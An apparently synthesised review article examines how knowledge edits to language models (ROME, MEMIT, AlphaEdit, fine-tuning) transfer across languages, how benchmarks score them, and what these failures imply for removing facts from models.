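# Cross-lingual knowledge editing failures as evidence about removing facts from language models

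## What is a knowledge edit, and how is its spread to other languages measured?

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and in the process it learns many facts about the world. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive, so researchers have built methods that make the correction directly.

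Most of this work began with edits that were both made and tested in English. Many models now answer in dozens of languages, and an edit made in one language often doesn't carry over to another. This is a practical problem for anyone who maintains a multilingual model. It may also matter for deleting facts altogether, which a company might have to do with private data or dangerous instructions. If a model still gives the old answer when asked in another language, the old fact is almost certainly still in the model.

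### A fact and its edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). A knowledge edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. *BABELEDITS* (Green, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as (s, r, o → o′), where o is the old object and o′ the new one.

Suppose someone edits a language model to change its answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome. They make the edit with the English prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the new answer "Rome". Then they test the edited model by asking in Chinese which city the tower is in. English is the editing language and Chinese is the test language. If the model outputs the Chinese name for Rome, the English edit has also taken effect in Chinese, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

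The new fact is deliberately false. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 such falsehoods, because a true correction can be too easy if the model may already have assigned it a high probability. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

### How a layer can work as a lookup

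Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each input token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the matrices as a memory, in which each row of the first is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the training passages that activated each key most. The students found a recognisable pattern for every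 key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to text about television shows.

However, there is no single pair to erase. A typical input activated hundreds of these pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every value in it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues used a coarser version of the same idea, which most editing methods are based on. They treat the whole pattern of activity after the first matrix as one key, and the second matrix as a table that maps this key to a value. To find where the table matters, they ran GPT-2 XL on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which tends to make the model lose the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the right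 answer's probability this recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, and there the MLPs contributed far more than attention (6.6 percentage points at the peak, against 1.6).

On this account, once the model has read "Tower", a middle layer forms a key that represents the Eiffel Tower and returns a value that encodes some of its properties, including its location in Paris. Later attention layers copy the relevant property to the end of the sentence. The tower's Chinese name consists of different tokens, so it may not produce the same key.

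The account is a working model of what editing methods write into a model, and it may be a poor guide to where the model stores facts. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that recall takes several stages, and that the layer an editor changes need not be the one that stores the fact.

### The families of editing method

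**Locate-and-edit methods** compute a small weight change at layers that seem to recall facts. The simplest is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues. It handles one fact at a time:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after a set of short random openings, and average the resulting activity at one middle layer. This average is the key for the Eiffel Tower.
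2. Search for a value which, if the layer returned it for that key, would make the model say "Rome". A second term in the search holds the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change the layer's second matrix so that the key now returns the new value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The edit writes the residual, which is the difference between the new value and the value the layer returned before. The residual comes entirely from prompts in the editing language, and the edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact stated with Seattle first need two separate edits. Since an edit does not carry over to the reversed sentence even within English, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another language.

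*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT solves for all the new key-value pairs together and spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the editing prompts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

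Large numbers of edits tend to damage other facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint against this. It samples the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts that the model should keep, and removes from the update every component that would change those keys' values. The proof that facts are preserved covers this sample, and facts outside it have less protection. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one on 68% of questions about neighbouring subjects, down from 89%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same figure, and found that performance held steady up to 3,000 successive edits but declined after about 5,000.

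**Fine-tuning edits** use ordinary gradient training to adjust the weights so that "Rome" becomes a more probable answer to the prompt. The plain form, FT, often changes other facts too. When Meng, Bau and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in every edited case, but also on nearly 90% of questions about neighbouring subjects (for an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the Louvre would be a neighbouring subject). FT-L limits how much any single weight can change. FT-M trains the second matrix of one MLP layer only on the tokens of the new answer. Green and colleagues class FT-L and FT-M with ROME because all three alter the same kind of matrix. ROME calculates the change with a formula instead of using repeated training steps.

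**Learned editors** are separate networks trained to edit a model. The best known is MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021). It uses small auxiliary networks to convert the gradient from fine-tuning on one example into a more targeted weight change. These networks are trained on many practice edits, with one penalty if the edited model fails to give the new answer to a reworded question and another if its answer to an unrelated question changes.

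**Methods that leave the weights alone** aim to change the model's answer even though the original weights still encode Paris. In-context editing, or IKE, puts the new fact and worked demonstrations before the user's question. Gated memories keep edits in a separate store and use it when a question looks relevant. SERAC does this with a trained classifier and a second model. GRACE compares the model's internal vector with stored keys and substitutes a stored vector when the match is close enough. For these methods, transfer to Chinese depends largely on whether the gate matches the Chinese question to the edit, or whether the model can use a fact stated in English to answer it.

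### The goal across languages

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, gave the cross-lingual task a formal definition. Let p be the model before the edit and p′ the model after it. Let y be the new answer, X the set of all inputs in the editing language that mean the same as the edited question, and T translation into the test language. In the editing language the edited model should satisfy

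p′(x) = y if x is in X, and p′(x) = p(x) otherwise.

In the test language it should satisfy

p′(x) = T(y) if x is in T(X), and p′(x) = p(x) otherwise.

In the example, every way of asking in Chinese where the Eiffel Tower stands should now produce the Chinese for "Rome", and every other Chinese question should get the same answer as before. The second condition is needed because a model that replied "Rome" to everything in Chinese would meet the first.

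The definition is a little too strict if read literally. "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" differs in meaning from the edited question, so the definition's second half would require the answer to remain France. But Wang and colleagues also want edited models to reason from the new fact, which would make the answer Italy. They test this separately and call it portability.

### Reading the scores

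Some of the usual measures differ in which question the edited model receives.

| Measure | Example question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The prompt used for the edit: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome |
| Generality | A rewording: "Which city do you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
| Locality | An unrelated question: "Which team does Messi play for?" | The same answer as before the edit |
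| Portability | A question that needs a further step: "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" | Italy |

Papers define reliability differently when more than one language is involved. Wang and colleagues measure it only in the editing language and count a Chinese question about the tower towards generality. Green and colleagues translate the editing prompt and report reliability in every test language. A reliability of 90% is evidence of transfer only in the second sense, where it can measure transfer directly.

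Efficacy and exact match are two ways to score an answer, and the choice between them can change a result a great deal. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. Suppose the edited model is asked a question in Chinese and assigns a probability of 3% to Rome (the new answer), 2% to Paris (the old answer) and 40% to London. Efficacy counts this case as a success, even though London is the model's most likely answer. Exact match counts an answer only if it equals the reference answer, so it would count this case as a failure.

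Even an unedited model scores well above zero on efficacy. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the CounterFact cases that Meng, Bau and colleagues tested. This baseline should be higher in a language where the model never learned the fact, because its choice between Paris and Rome is then close to random. An efficacy of 50% in Urdu could therefore mean that half the edits transferred or that none did, and we can't tell which without the unedited model's score in Urdu.

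Exact match makes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that appear in an unexpected form. This happens more often across languages, where names have several spellings and the reference answer may itself be a mistranslation. Green and colleagues found a machine translation that rendered the country Turkey in German as *Truthahn*, the bird. Their own test set accepts any of an entity's known names. Wang and colleagues report both exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping tokens. The two scores can differ widely. When ROME edits made in English were tested on reworded questions in Chinese, one model scored 27% by F1 and 7% by exact match.

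### Three outcomes, and what deletion would require

When asked a question in the test language, the model may give the new answer (Rome), the old answer (Paris), or neither, such as London, a refusal or gibberish. Exact match counts everything except the new answer as a failure, while efficacy compares only Rome with Paris. Whether a failure is the old answer or something else hardly matters to someone who only wants the edit to work, but it matters a lot for deletion. Answering "Paris" in Chinese shows that the old fact is still available, whereas "London" might mean that the edit damaged it or that the model never knew it in Chinese.

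Someone editing the fact wants the model to say Rome, while someone deleting it wants Paris to be unrecoverable and may not care what the model says instead. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe editing as redirecting a question to a new target. They tried to adapt it to unlearning, which aims to remove specified material from trained models, and used the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or a polite evasion as the new target.

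Their results show how easy it is to confuse the two goals. They worked with facts about invented authors and compared each edited model with one that had never seen those facts, using a statistical test in which a p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. In-context editing with wrong answers passed, with a p-value of 0.249, and none of the four standard unlearning methods did. But in-context editing changes no weights, so the model still contained every fact. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, a 2024 study of reversing in-context edits, trained reversal tokens brought back the original answer in more than 80% of cases.

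Suppressing a fact stops a model from producing it under some prompts, while removing it leaves nothing in the weights from which it can be recovered. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level between the two, at which the knowledge is weaker and only partial recovery may be possible. That seems right for neural networks, where a fact can be partly present.

Some researchers define removal by comparison with retraining rather than by whether the fact can be recovered. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for cases where the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of training data. By this standard, even a successful edit is not a deletion, because it overwrites an answer but leaves the influence of the old data in place. The standard works well for a single person's records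 but poorly for a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower, which appears in countless documents and follows from other facts. Yoon and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, asking whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the tower stands in the French capital. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that even full retraining doesn't guarantee what a model will output, since it can generalise to something close to data it never saw.

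For a fact of this kind, it is more useful to test whether the fact can be recovered, and the test has to cover more than the model's answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires that nobody can recover the fact from the model's outputs or from its hidden representations, the vectors inside the model. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) shows why the hidden representations need to be tested too, though in image classifiers and not language models. After most of 12 unlearning methods, steering the internal features restored much of what the model had supposedly forgotten.

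Asking in another language is a much easier way to try to recover a fact, because it needs no access to the weights. Yoon and colleagues list it with rewording and jailbreak prompts among the simple changes that often bring "forgotten" content back. A single success shows that the fact was not removed, but a failure is only weak evidence of removal, because a question in another language or a probe of the hidden states might still recover "Paris".

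## How often do edits made in one language fail in another?

Edits usually fail to carry over when the two languages are very different, and fail perhaps half the time when they are similar. After English edits with ROME or MEMIT, four bilingual models gave the new answer in Chinese in 1% to 11% of cases. The share is sometimes near half when English edits are tested in German, French, Spanish or Italian. Other published figures are very different, mainly because researchers score answers in different ways. Some scores that look like partial transfer are probably what the model would have got without the edit.

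### English edits tested in Chinese

In 2023 Wang and colleagues built a test set called Bi-ZsRE from ZsRE, a set of English factual questions that researchers often use to test editing methods. GPT-4 translated the 1,037 test facts into Chinese, and three translators corrected about 6% of the translations. The team edited four models that handle both languages, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for edits made in English.

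| Model | Method | Editing prompt | English rewording | Chinese rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | ROME | 97.20 | 87.85 | 6.75 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | MEMIT | 92.48 | 81.97 | 6.75 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | 67.98 | 55.06 | 3.28 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | MEMIT | 74.64 | 61.43 | 3.95 |
| Baichuan-7B | ROME | 52.36 | 42.53 | 1.45 |
| Baichuan-7B | MEMIT | 54.97 | 49.66 | 2.51 |
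| Baichuan2-7B | ROME | 81.97 | 59.88 | 7.52 |
| Baichuan2-7B | MEMIT | 83.32 | 73.19 | 11.09 |

The last two columns are the fair comparison, because the Chinese questions are translations of the English rewordings. With ROME on Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, the score falls from 87.85% on the English rewordings to 6.75% on the Chinese questions.

The same result looks much better by F1, the looser token-overlap score. ROME scores 26.65% in Chinese on that model, but this doesn't mean that about a quarter of the edits worked, because MEND scored 17.08% on the same questions without a single exact match. On Baichuan-7B the gap is smaller. KN, an older method that alters individual key-value pairs, scored 19.69% by F1 in Chinese, against 24.45% for ROME, even though KN never produced the new answer exactly in either language. It had not simply broken the model, since about 81% of the model's answers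 to unrelated Chinese questions stayed exactly the same. Wrong answers would therefore get most of the F1 score that ROME gets in Chinese.

Little of the failure here can come from exact-match scoring rejecting correct answers because of their wording. When Wang and colleagues put the English edit in the prompt instead of the weights, Baichuan-7B matched the Chinese reference answer 98.65% of the time. ROME, which edits the weights, scored 1.45% on the same questions and reference answers.

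An English edit can also change a model's answers to unrelated Chinese questions, even when the new fact doesn't carry over to Chinese. On Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, ROME's English edits altered about 32% of these unrelated answers, nearly five times the share of edited facts that the model got right in Chinese. On the other three models, 4% to 15% of unrelated answers changed.

Even within English, the edits generalized poorly. ROME scored no more than 2.31% on any of the four models when English questions needed a further step, such as naming the country of a tower whose city had been changed. Some of what looks like a language barrier may arise because the edits affect only close rewordings of their own prompts.

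Results for edits in the opposite direction are harder to interpret. For ROME edits made in Chinese on Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, the reported score is 20.15% on the prompts used for the edits (reliability) and 39.92% on Chinese rewordings of those prompts. The rewordings should be harder, so something is probably wrong with these figures, and they are poor evidence about transfer.

### Six languages and two labels

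*Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh, 2024) extended the test to English, French and Spanish, which use the Latin script, and to Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, which it groups as Indic. The models tested were small even for 2024: mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which process text but aren't designed to generate it, and BLOOM-560M, a generative model with 560 million parameters.

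The task was also simpler than answering a question, because the model only had to label a statement as supported or refuted. Each edit flipped the label of one of 1,193 statements, and the test checked whether the model also gave the new label to a paraphrase in another language. The table shows the results, in per cent, for MEND edits to the last four layers of mBERT, which the team had first trained on the task in English. Rows are editing languages and columns are test languages.

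| | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| French | 88.4 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 58.1 | 63.4 |
| Spanish | 75.9 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Hindi | 59.3 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Gujarati | 53.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 85.5 | 99.2 | 90.1 |
| Bengali | 56.1 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 99.7 |

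Transfer is high within each group and much lower between groups. The size of the gap is uncertain because a model can score well by guessing when there are only two labels, and the table doesn't include the unedited model's score as a baseline.

The floor appears to be a little above 50%. Beniwal and colleagues edited four different sets of mBERT's layers, and none of the 144 resulting scores is below 51.9%, though many are just above it. If the floor is about 52%, the English-to-Hindi score of 71.3% means that the edit changed the label in about 40% of the cases where it could have. The share would be about 17% for English to Gujarati and 98% for English to French, so the gap between the two groups would be wider than it looks in the raw scores.

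Poor translation can't be the main reason that edits made in English scored only 59.9% in Gujarati, because edits made in Hindi scored 90.4% there. Translation quality is still a concern, especially for Gujarati. Native speakers checked a sample of 150 machine translations and, under a relaxed standard, accepted about 92% or 93% of those in French, Hindi and Bengali, but only 74% of those in Gujarati.

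In BLOOM-560M, Hindi edits to the last layers scored 43.6% in Hindi, and Bengali edits scored 47.5% in Bengali. These edits didn't work in their own language, so they can't show whether edits transfer to another. Gujarati edits to the middle layers scored higher in Bengali (76.6%) than in Gujarati (62.7%). A fact is unlikely to transfer better than it was learned, so it is more likely that these edits pushed the model towards one of the two labels for this kind of text.

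### Is it the script or the language family?

Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested English, German, French, Chinese and Japanese in *MLaKE*. They chose facts that Wikidata, a public database, holds in all five languages, which let them avoid translating an English test set. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and experts in each language reviewed them. Their test set has 5,360 single-step questions, 1,072 for each language. An answer counts as correct if it contains the new object or any of its known aliases, which avoids many spelling problems.

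MEMIT edits transferred best among English, German and French, and much less well from these to Chinese and Japanese. Transfer between Chinese and Japanese fell in between. Wei and colleagues attribute this to language family, since the three European languages are all Indo-European. But those three also share an alphabet, so the effect of family can't be separated from that of script in these results.

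The six languages in the mBERT results are all Indo-European, so belonging to the same broad family doesn't guarantee transfer. A shared script isn't necessary either, because three of the six, Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, each have their own and edits still transfer easily between them. Those three do belong to the same branch of the family and share much of their vocabulary. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but have many written characters in common, and edits transfer better between them than between either one and English. Close relation and shared characters each seem to help, and edits seem to transfer worst between languages that have neither.

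Many MLaKE edits failed before transfer was even in question. These are MEMIT's scores, in per cent, when the editing and test languages were the same:

| Model | English | German | French | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.73 | 23.79 | 44.22 | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 75.47 | 59.51 | 51.12 | 20.24 | 43.38 |

Chinese edits to Vicuna worked only 3.73% of the time in Chinese, so they were unlikely to work in English. The English edits and most of the edits to Qwen are a better test of whether an edit made in one language works in another.

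Part of the reason may be how a model splits names into tokens. MEMIT writes its edit at the last token of the subject. When Wei and colleagues used the last token of the sentence instead, MEMIT's English score on Vicuna fell from 60.73% to 4.91%. Vicuna uses an average of 11.77 tokens for a Chinese subject and 4.04 for an English one, so the last token of a Chinese name probably carries less information about the whole name. Qwen, which uses only 5.17 tokens in Chinese, was also much easier to edit in Chinese.

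The method also requires the words that name the subject to be marked, and MLaKE doesn't mark them. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) had to mark them by hand for 100 facts in each of three languages before editing. Any mistake in identifying the subject would lower a score for reasons unrelated to transfer.

### Editing in English compared with editing in the test language

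A low score in German after an English edit might only mean that the fact is hard to edit in German. To find out, one can edit the model directly in German and see how well that works. Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, made this comparison with about 550 facts from each of CounterFact and ZsRE, translated from English into seven languages. For ROME edits to Mistral-7B on the CounterFact facts, the edited model's output contained the new answer in these shares of cases:

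| Test language | Edited in the test language | Edited in English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 83% | 50% |
| Spanish | 81% | 57% |
| Italian | 86% | 47% |
| French | 83% | 49% |

These scores are easier to trust than those from the two-label task. CounterFact's new answers are false, so an unedited model should score close to zero. English edits therefore transferred to the other European languages, at 55% to 70% of the rate of direct editing. On the ZsRE facts, English edits scored lower, at 31% to 39%, and so did direct edits, at 49% to 58%. The scores also depend on the model and editing method. MEMIT edits made in English to another model, TowerInstruct-7B, scored only 10% to 12% in these languages on ZsRE.

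Edits made in English rarely transferred to Tamil or Kannada. A Llama model adapted to Tamil gave the new answer in 48% of cases after MEMIT edits in Tamil, but in 1% after MEMIT edits in English. For Kannada, the rates with ROME were 21% after edits in Kannada and 1% after edits in English. These results show that the models can learn a new fact in Tamil or Kannada, but they don't establish that the English edits worked in English.

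The Hindi results for ROME and MEMIT contradict each other. With ROME, edits made directly in Hindi scored 2% and edits made in English scored 56%. With MEMIT, direct edits scored 45% and English edits scored 2%. No property of Hindi would explain this reversal, and a fault in the editing runs seems more likely.

Machine translation can distort test questions, as an example from this study shows. One English question asked which language family the official language of Sastamala, a Finnish town, belongs to. Google Translate's French version, translated back into English, asks "Which family language" it belongs to. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such questions as sentences to complete before translating them. The problem mainly affected questions that needed a further step of reasoning, which the table above doesn't include.

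### Facts written in Chinese first

Even when translated well, an English test set still covers people and places that matter to English speakers, and a model may know little about them in Chinese. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tried to correct for this in *CLM-Bench*. Using the language model DeepSeek-R1 and human reviewers, they wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese and then matched each one with an English version. The facts cover 24 fields, the largest of which is Chinese literature. Not all of them are specific to Chinese culture, though, and the sample entry in the paper concerns the economy of medieval Europe.

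The team made 1,000 edits at a time to four models. The table shows the reliability of MEMIT and PMET on Llama3-8B, in per cent. PMET is a related locate-and-edit method meant to make more precise changes. In this study, reliability covers the editing prompt in both languages.

| Method | Editing language | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
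| MEMIT | English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.83 | 19.50 |
| PMET | English | 43.15 | 19.60 |

Edits may have transferred between Chinese and English less often than the scores suggest. About a fifth of the Chinese edits appeared to work in English, and over two fifths of the English edits appeared to work in Chinese. But PMET scored about 19.5% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese whichever language the team edited in, as if its edits had no effect on the edited facts. If an unedited model would get the same scores, then MEMIT's Chinese edits had no effect in English, and its English edits raised the Chinese score by only about one percentage point.

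Hu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models, so this can't be checked directly, but several of their other results suggest the same. With 10, 100 and 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, the score stayed between 18.8% and 21.0% in English after Chinese edits, and between 42.9% and 44.4% in Chinese after English edits. Editing different layers hardly changed either score.

The clearest sign that English scores don't only measure transfer comes from edits that failed in the language they were made in. After Chinese edits with MEMIT, llama2-chinese-7B scored only 13.23% in Chinese but 30.27% in English, and Mistral-7B scored 6.99% in Chinese and 27.35% in English. A fact that the model didn't learn in Chinese can't have transferred to English, so the English scores must have another source. PMET's English scores on llama2-chinese-7B were also close to 30%, regardless of the editing language.

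An unedited model could score 43% on deliberately false answers probably because the score gives credit for each matching token. When the team edited just one fact, the cross-lingual scores were 40% and 33%, which would be impossible if a single answer could only be right or wrong. Many wrong answers share tokens with the right one. In Chinese, for example, "Tang dynasty" and "Song dynasty" differ in only one of their two characters.

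PMET is an imperfect stand-in for no edit, because its Chinese edits changed the model enough to lower the locality score in Chinese to 70.23%. The floor in Chinese could therefore be a few points away from 43%. That would matter little for the main result, because English edits with MEMIT raised the English score from about 20% to 75% while the Chinese score hardly moved.

Edits made in Chinese scored 63.21% in Chinese, only about 20 points above the floor, so many of them failed in Chinese too. Edits made in English are again the stronger evidence about failure across languages.

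Some of the other runs damaged the model, so their results don't measure transfer. After 1,000 Chinese edits with AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B scored 1.85% in Chinese, far below the apparent floor. Qwen2-7B scored under 1% in the language of the edit after editing with PMET. The settings may have partly caused the damage, since AlphaEdit's developers made 2,000 edits to the same Llama model without such a collapse.

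CLM-Bench weakens the idea that edits fail to transfer because test sets derived from English cover the wrong facts. It uses facts chosen to be familiar in Chinese, yet MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B barely transferred in either direction. Test sets derived from English are still in use. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests edits on a version of ZsRE with 700 items in 12 languages.

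### A newer model and a different score

In November 2026 Verma and colleagues reported results for English edits to Llama-3.1-8B. They scored answers by efficacy, which compares only the new answer with the old one. The scores below are percentages for CounterFact.

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.78 | 72.62 | 49.61 | 46.70 | 33.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.99 | 89.61 | 58.74 | 54.08 | 57.86 |
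| MEMIT | 5.15 | 13.02 | 7.09 | 8.65 | 0.87 |

AlphaEdit gives the clearest comparison because its edits nearly always worked in English. They worked almost as often in German but much less often in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, which matches the pattern from 2024. ROME's edits worked only about half the time in English and, surprisingly, more often in German, so its results are hard to interpret.

AlphaEdit's English edits seem to have moved the new answer ahead of the old one in about half of the Hindi, Urdu and Chinese cases. Its scores in these languages, between 54% and 59%, are close to what guessing would produce, but an unedited model would probably score much lower. MEMIT's edits largely failed even in English, so the scores in its row should be close to those of an unedited model, or above them if some edits had an effect. An unedited model should therefore score no more than about 13%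 in any of the three languages, and near 1% in Chinese.

This is much more transfer than the 1% to 11% that Wang and colleagues found in Chinese, or the roughly one point that CLM-Bench suggests. Differences in methods and test facts may account for part of the gap. But efficacy can also count an edit as successful when a third answer is the most probable, while exact match counts it as a failure. English edits may therefore weaken the old answer in a distant language more often than they replace it with the new one.

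### What survives the objections

None of these studies edited a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger models. The best models of 2026 also handle many languages far better than the models tested. Wei and colleagues found that edits made in a language worked better when the model already answered questions well in that language. Larger models may therefore be easier to edit in Chinese or Hindi, but this finding doesn't show whether an English edit would also transfer to those languages more often. Among the four models in Bi-ZsRE, Baichuan2-7B had the best Chinese and the most transfer, but Baichuan-7B had the second-best Chinese and the least transfer.

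In models of this size, edits made in one language do fail in another, including edits that worked well in English, edits tested on questions the same model could answer correctly when the new fact was in its prompt, and edits of facts first written in Chinese. A large share of edits transfer between English and other European languages, though fewer than succeed when the edit is made directly in the test language. Locate-and-edit methods rarely make the model give the new answer in Chinese after an edit in English. The exact rates are much less certain, and any score from a two-label task or a token-overlap measure should be read alongside the unedited model's score.

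## Do fine-tuning edits spread further than locate-and-edit ones?

When researchers edit one fact at a time, the fine-tuning method FT-M carries English edits into other languages somewhat better than the locate-and-edit methods ROME and MEMIT. Other forms of fine-tuning do worse, mostly because their edits already fail in English. None of the fine-tuning methods in these studies makes English edits work reliably in Chinese.

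Most of the evidence so far comes from locate-and-edit methods. Verma and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual transfer is strongly limited when such a method uses information from only one language. If fine-tuning had no such limit, the failures might only reflect how ROME and similar methods work, which would make them weaker evidence about how models store facts.

An English edit can score badly in French because the model doesn't give the new answer even to the editing prompt, because it gives that answer only to the prompt's exact wording, or because the edit works in English but not in French. Only the last is a failure of transfer, so a fair comparison has to separate the three.

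### Editing known facts in 13 languages

*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether languages share one stored copy of a fact, but its experiment also compares editing methods. The test set, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and seven scripts, covering 14 relations such as a person's birth city. Each relation has three phrasings in every language, all of which stop just before the answer, for example "Bach was born in the city of". Chatbots drafted the phrasings, and professional translators or native speakers corrected them.

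The team edited 500 facts in each language, all of which the model already answered correctly in that language. Each edit replaced the correct answer with a false one taken from another fact with the same relation. The model's answer counted only if it matched the false one exactly, so an unedited model should score close to zero.

The methods were ROME, MEMIT and a simple form of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning changed the weights of all the middle layers and used a single training example, the editing prompt followed by the new answer. All three methods left more than 70% of unrelated answers correct on average, so widespread damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results.

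The table shows results for English edits to Mistral-7B, in per cent. The first column of scores gives the share of edits that succeeded. The other columns give the average score on rewordings in each language, for successful edits only.

| Method | Edit took | English | French | Italian | Spanish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90 | 66 | 42 | 41 | 44 | 10 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 30 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

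Fine-tuning edits succeeded more often than ROME edits, but they did less than half as well on English rewordings. The model had mostly learned to complete one particular sentence.

Fine-tuning's low score on English rewordings accounts for much of its low score in French. ROME scored 66% on English rewordings and 42% in French, a French-to-English ratio of 0.64. Fine-tuning scored 30% and 15%, a ratio of 0.50. If fine-tuning had scored 66% on English rewordings and kept its own ratio, it would have scored 33% in French, which would close 18 points of the 27-point gap between the methods. The other nine points come from a difference in how well the edits carried over from English to French.

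Even that difference isn't consistent across models. On the other three models in the published comparison, the ratio of French to English scores was 0.57, 0.63 and 0.87 for ROME, and 0.67, 0.63 and 0.82 for fine-tuning. (The 0.67 comes from scores of only 4% and 6%, so it is very imprecise.) Adding Italian and Spanish gives 12 comparisons over the four models. ROME has the higher ratio in six, fine-tuning has it in five, and one is a tie. Among languages that use the Latin script, edits that still work when the English prompt is reworded seem to carry over to other languages about equally well with either method.

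With both methods, edits also transferred more easily from French to English than from English to French. French edits to Mistral with ROME scored 70% on English rewordings and 69% on French ones, so they worked just as well in English. With fine-tuning, the scores were 23% on English rewordings and 25% on French ones.

Both methods score 1% in Chinese, so these scores don't show which method's edits spread further. A model could score 1% by chance, because the false answers are common ones for their relation, and a relation such as "continent" has very few possible answers.

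Ifergan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the results of different editing methods and take this as a sign that their findings don't depend on the method. The correlation does show that the methods largely agree on which pairs of languages transfer well. But one method's edits could still transfer better overall, because a correlation stays high even if one method's scores are all half the other's.

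### How the training is done

Model-editing researchers have generally regarded fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues, for example, call locate-and-edit methods the most effective family for lasting edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation comes from how researchers have run it.

The usual editing code trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns, so later edits can overwrite earlier ones. The team made 1,000 English edits to Llama 3 8B with FT-M and tracked them in five groups of 200. By the end, about 96% of the edits in the last group still worked, but only 51% of those in the first. They then trained in the ordinary way, going through the whole set of facts several times, and 97% to 99% of the edits in every group worked.

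When there is only one edit, the order of training can't matter, but other training choices can. According to Yang and colleagues, FT-L trains only on the last token of the new answer. If the answer is "New York", it might train the model to produce only "York". In tests with three models and two sets of facts, FT-L succeeded on at most 0.6% of editing prompts, even with the better training order.

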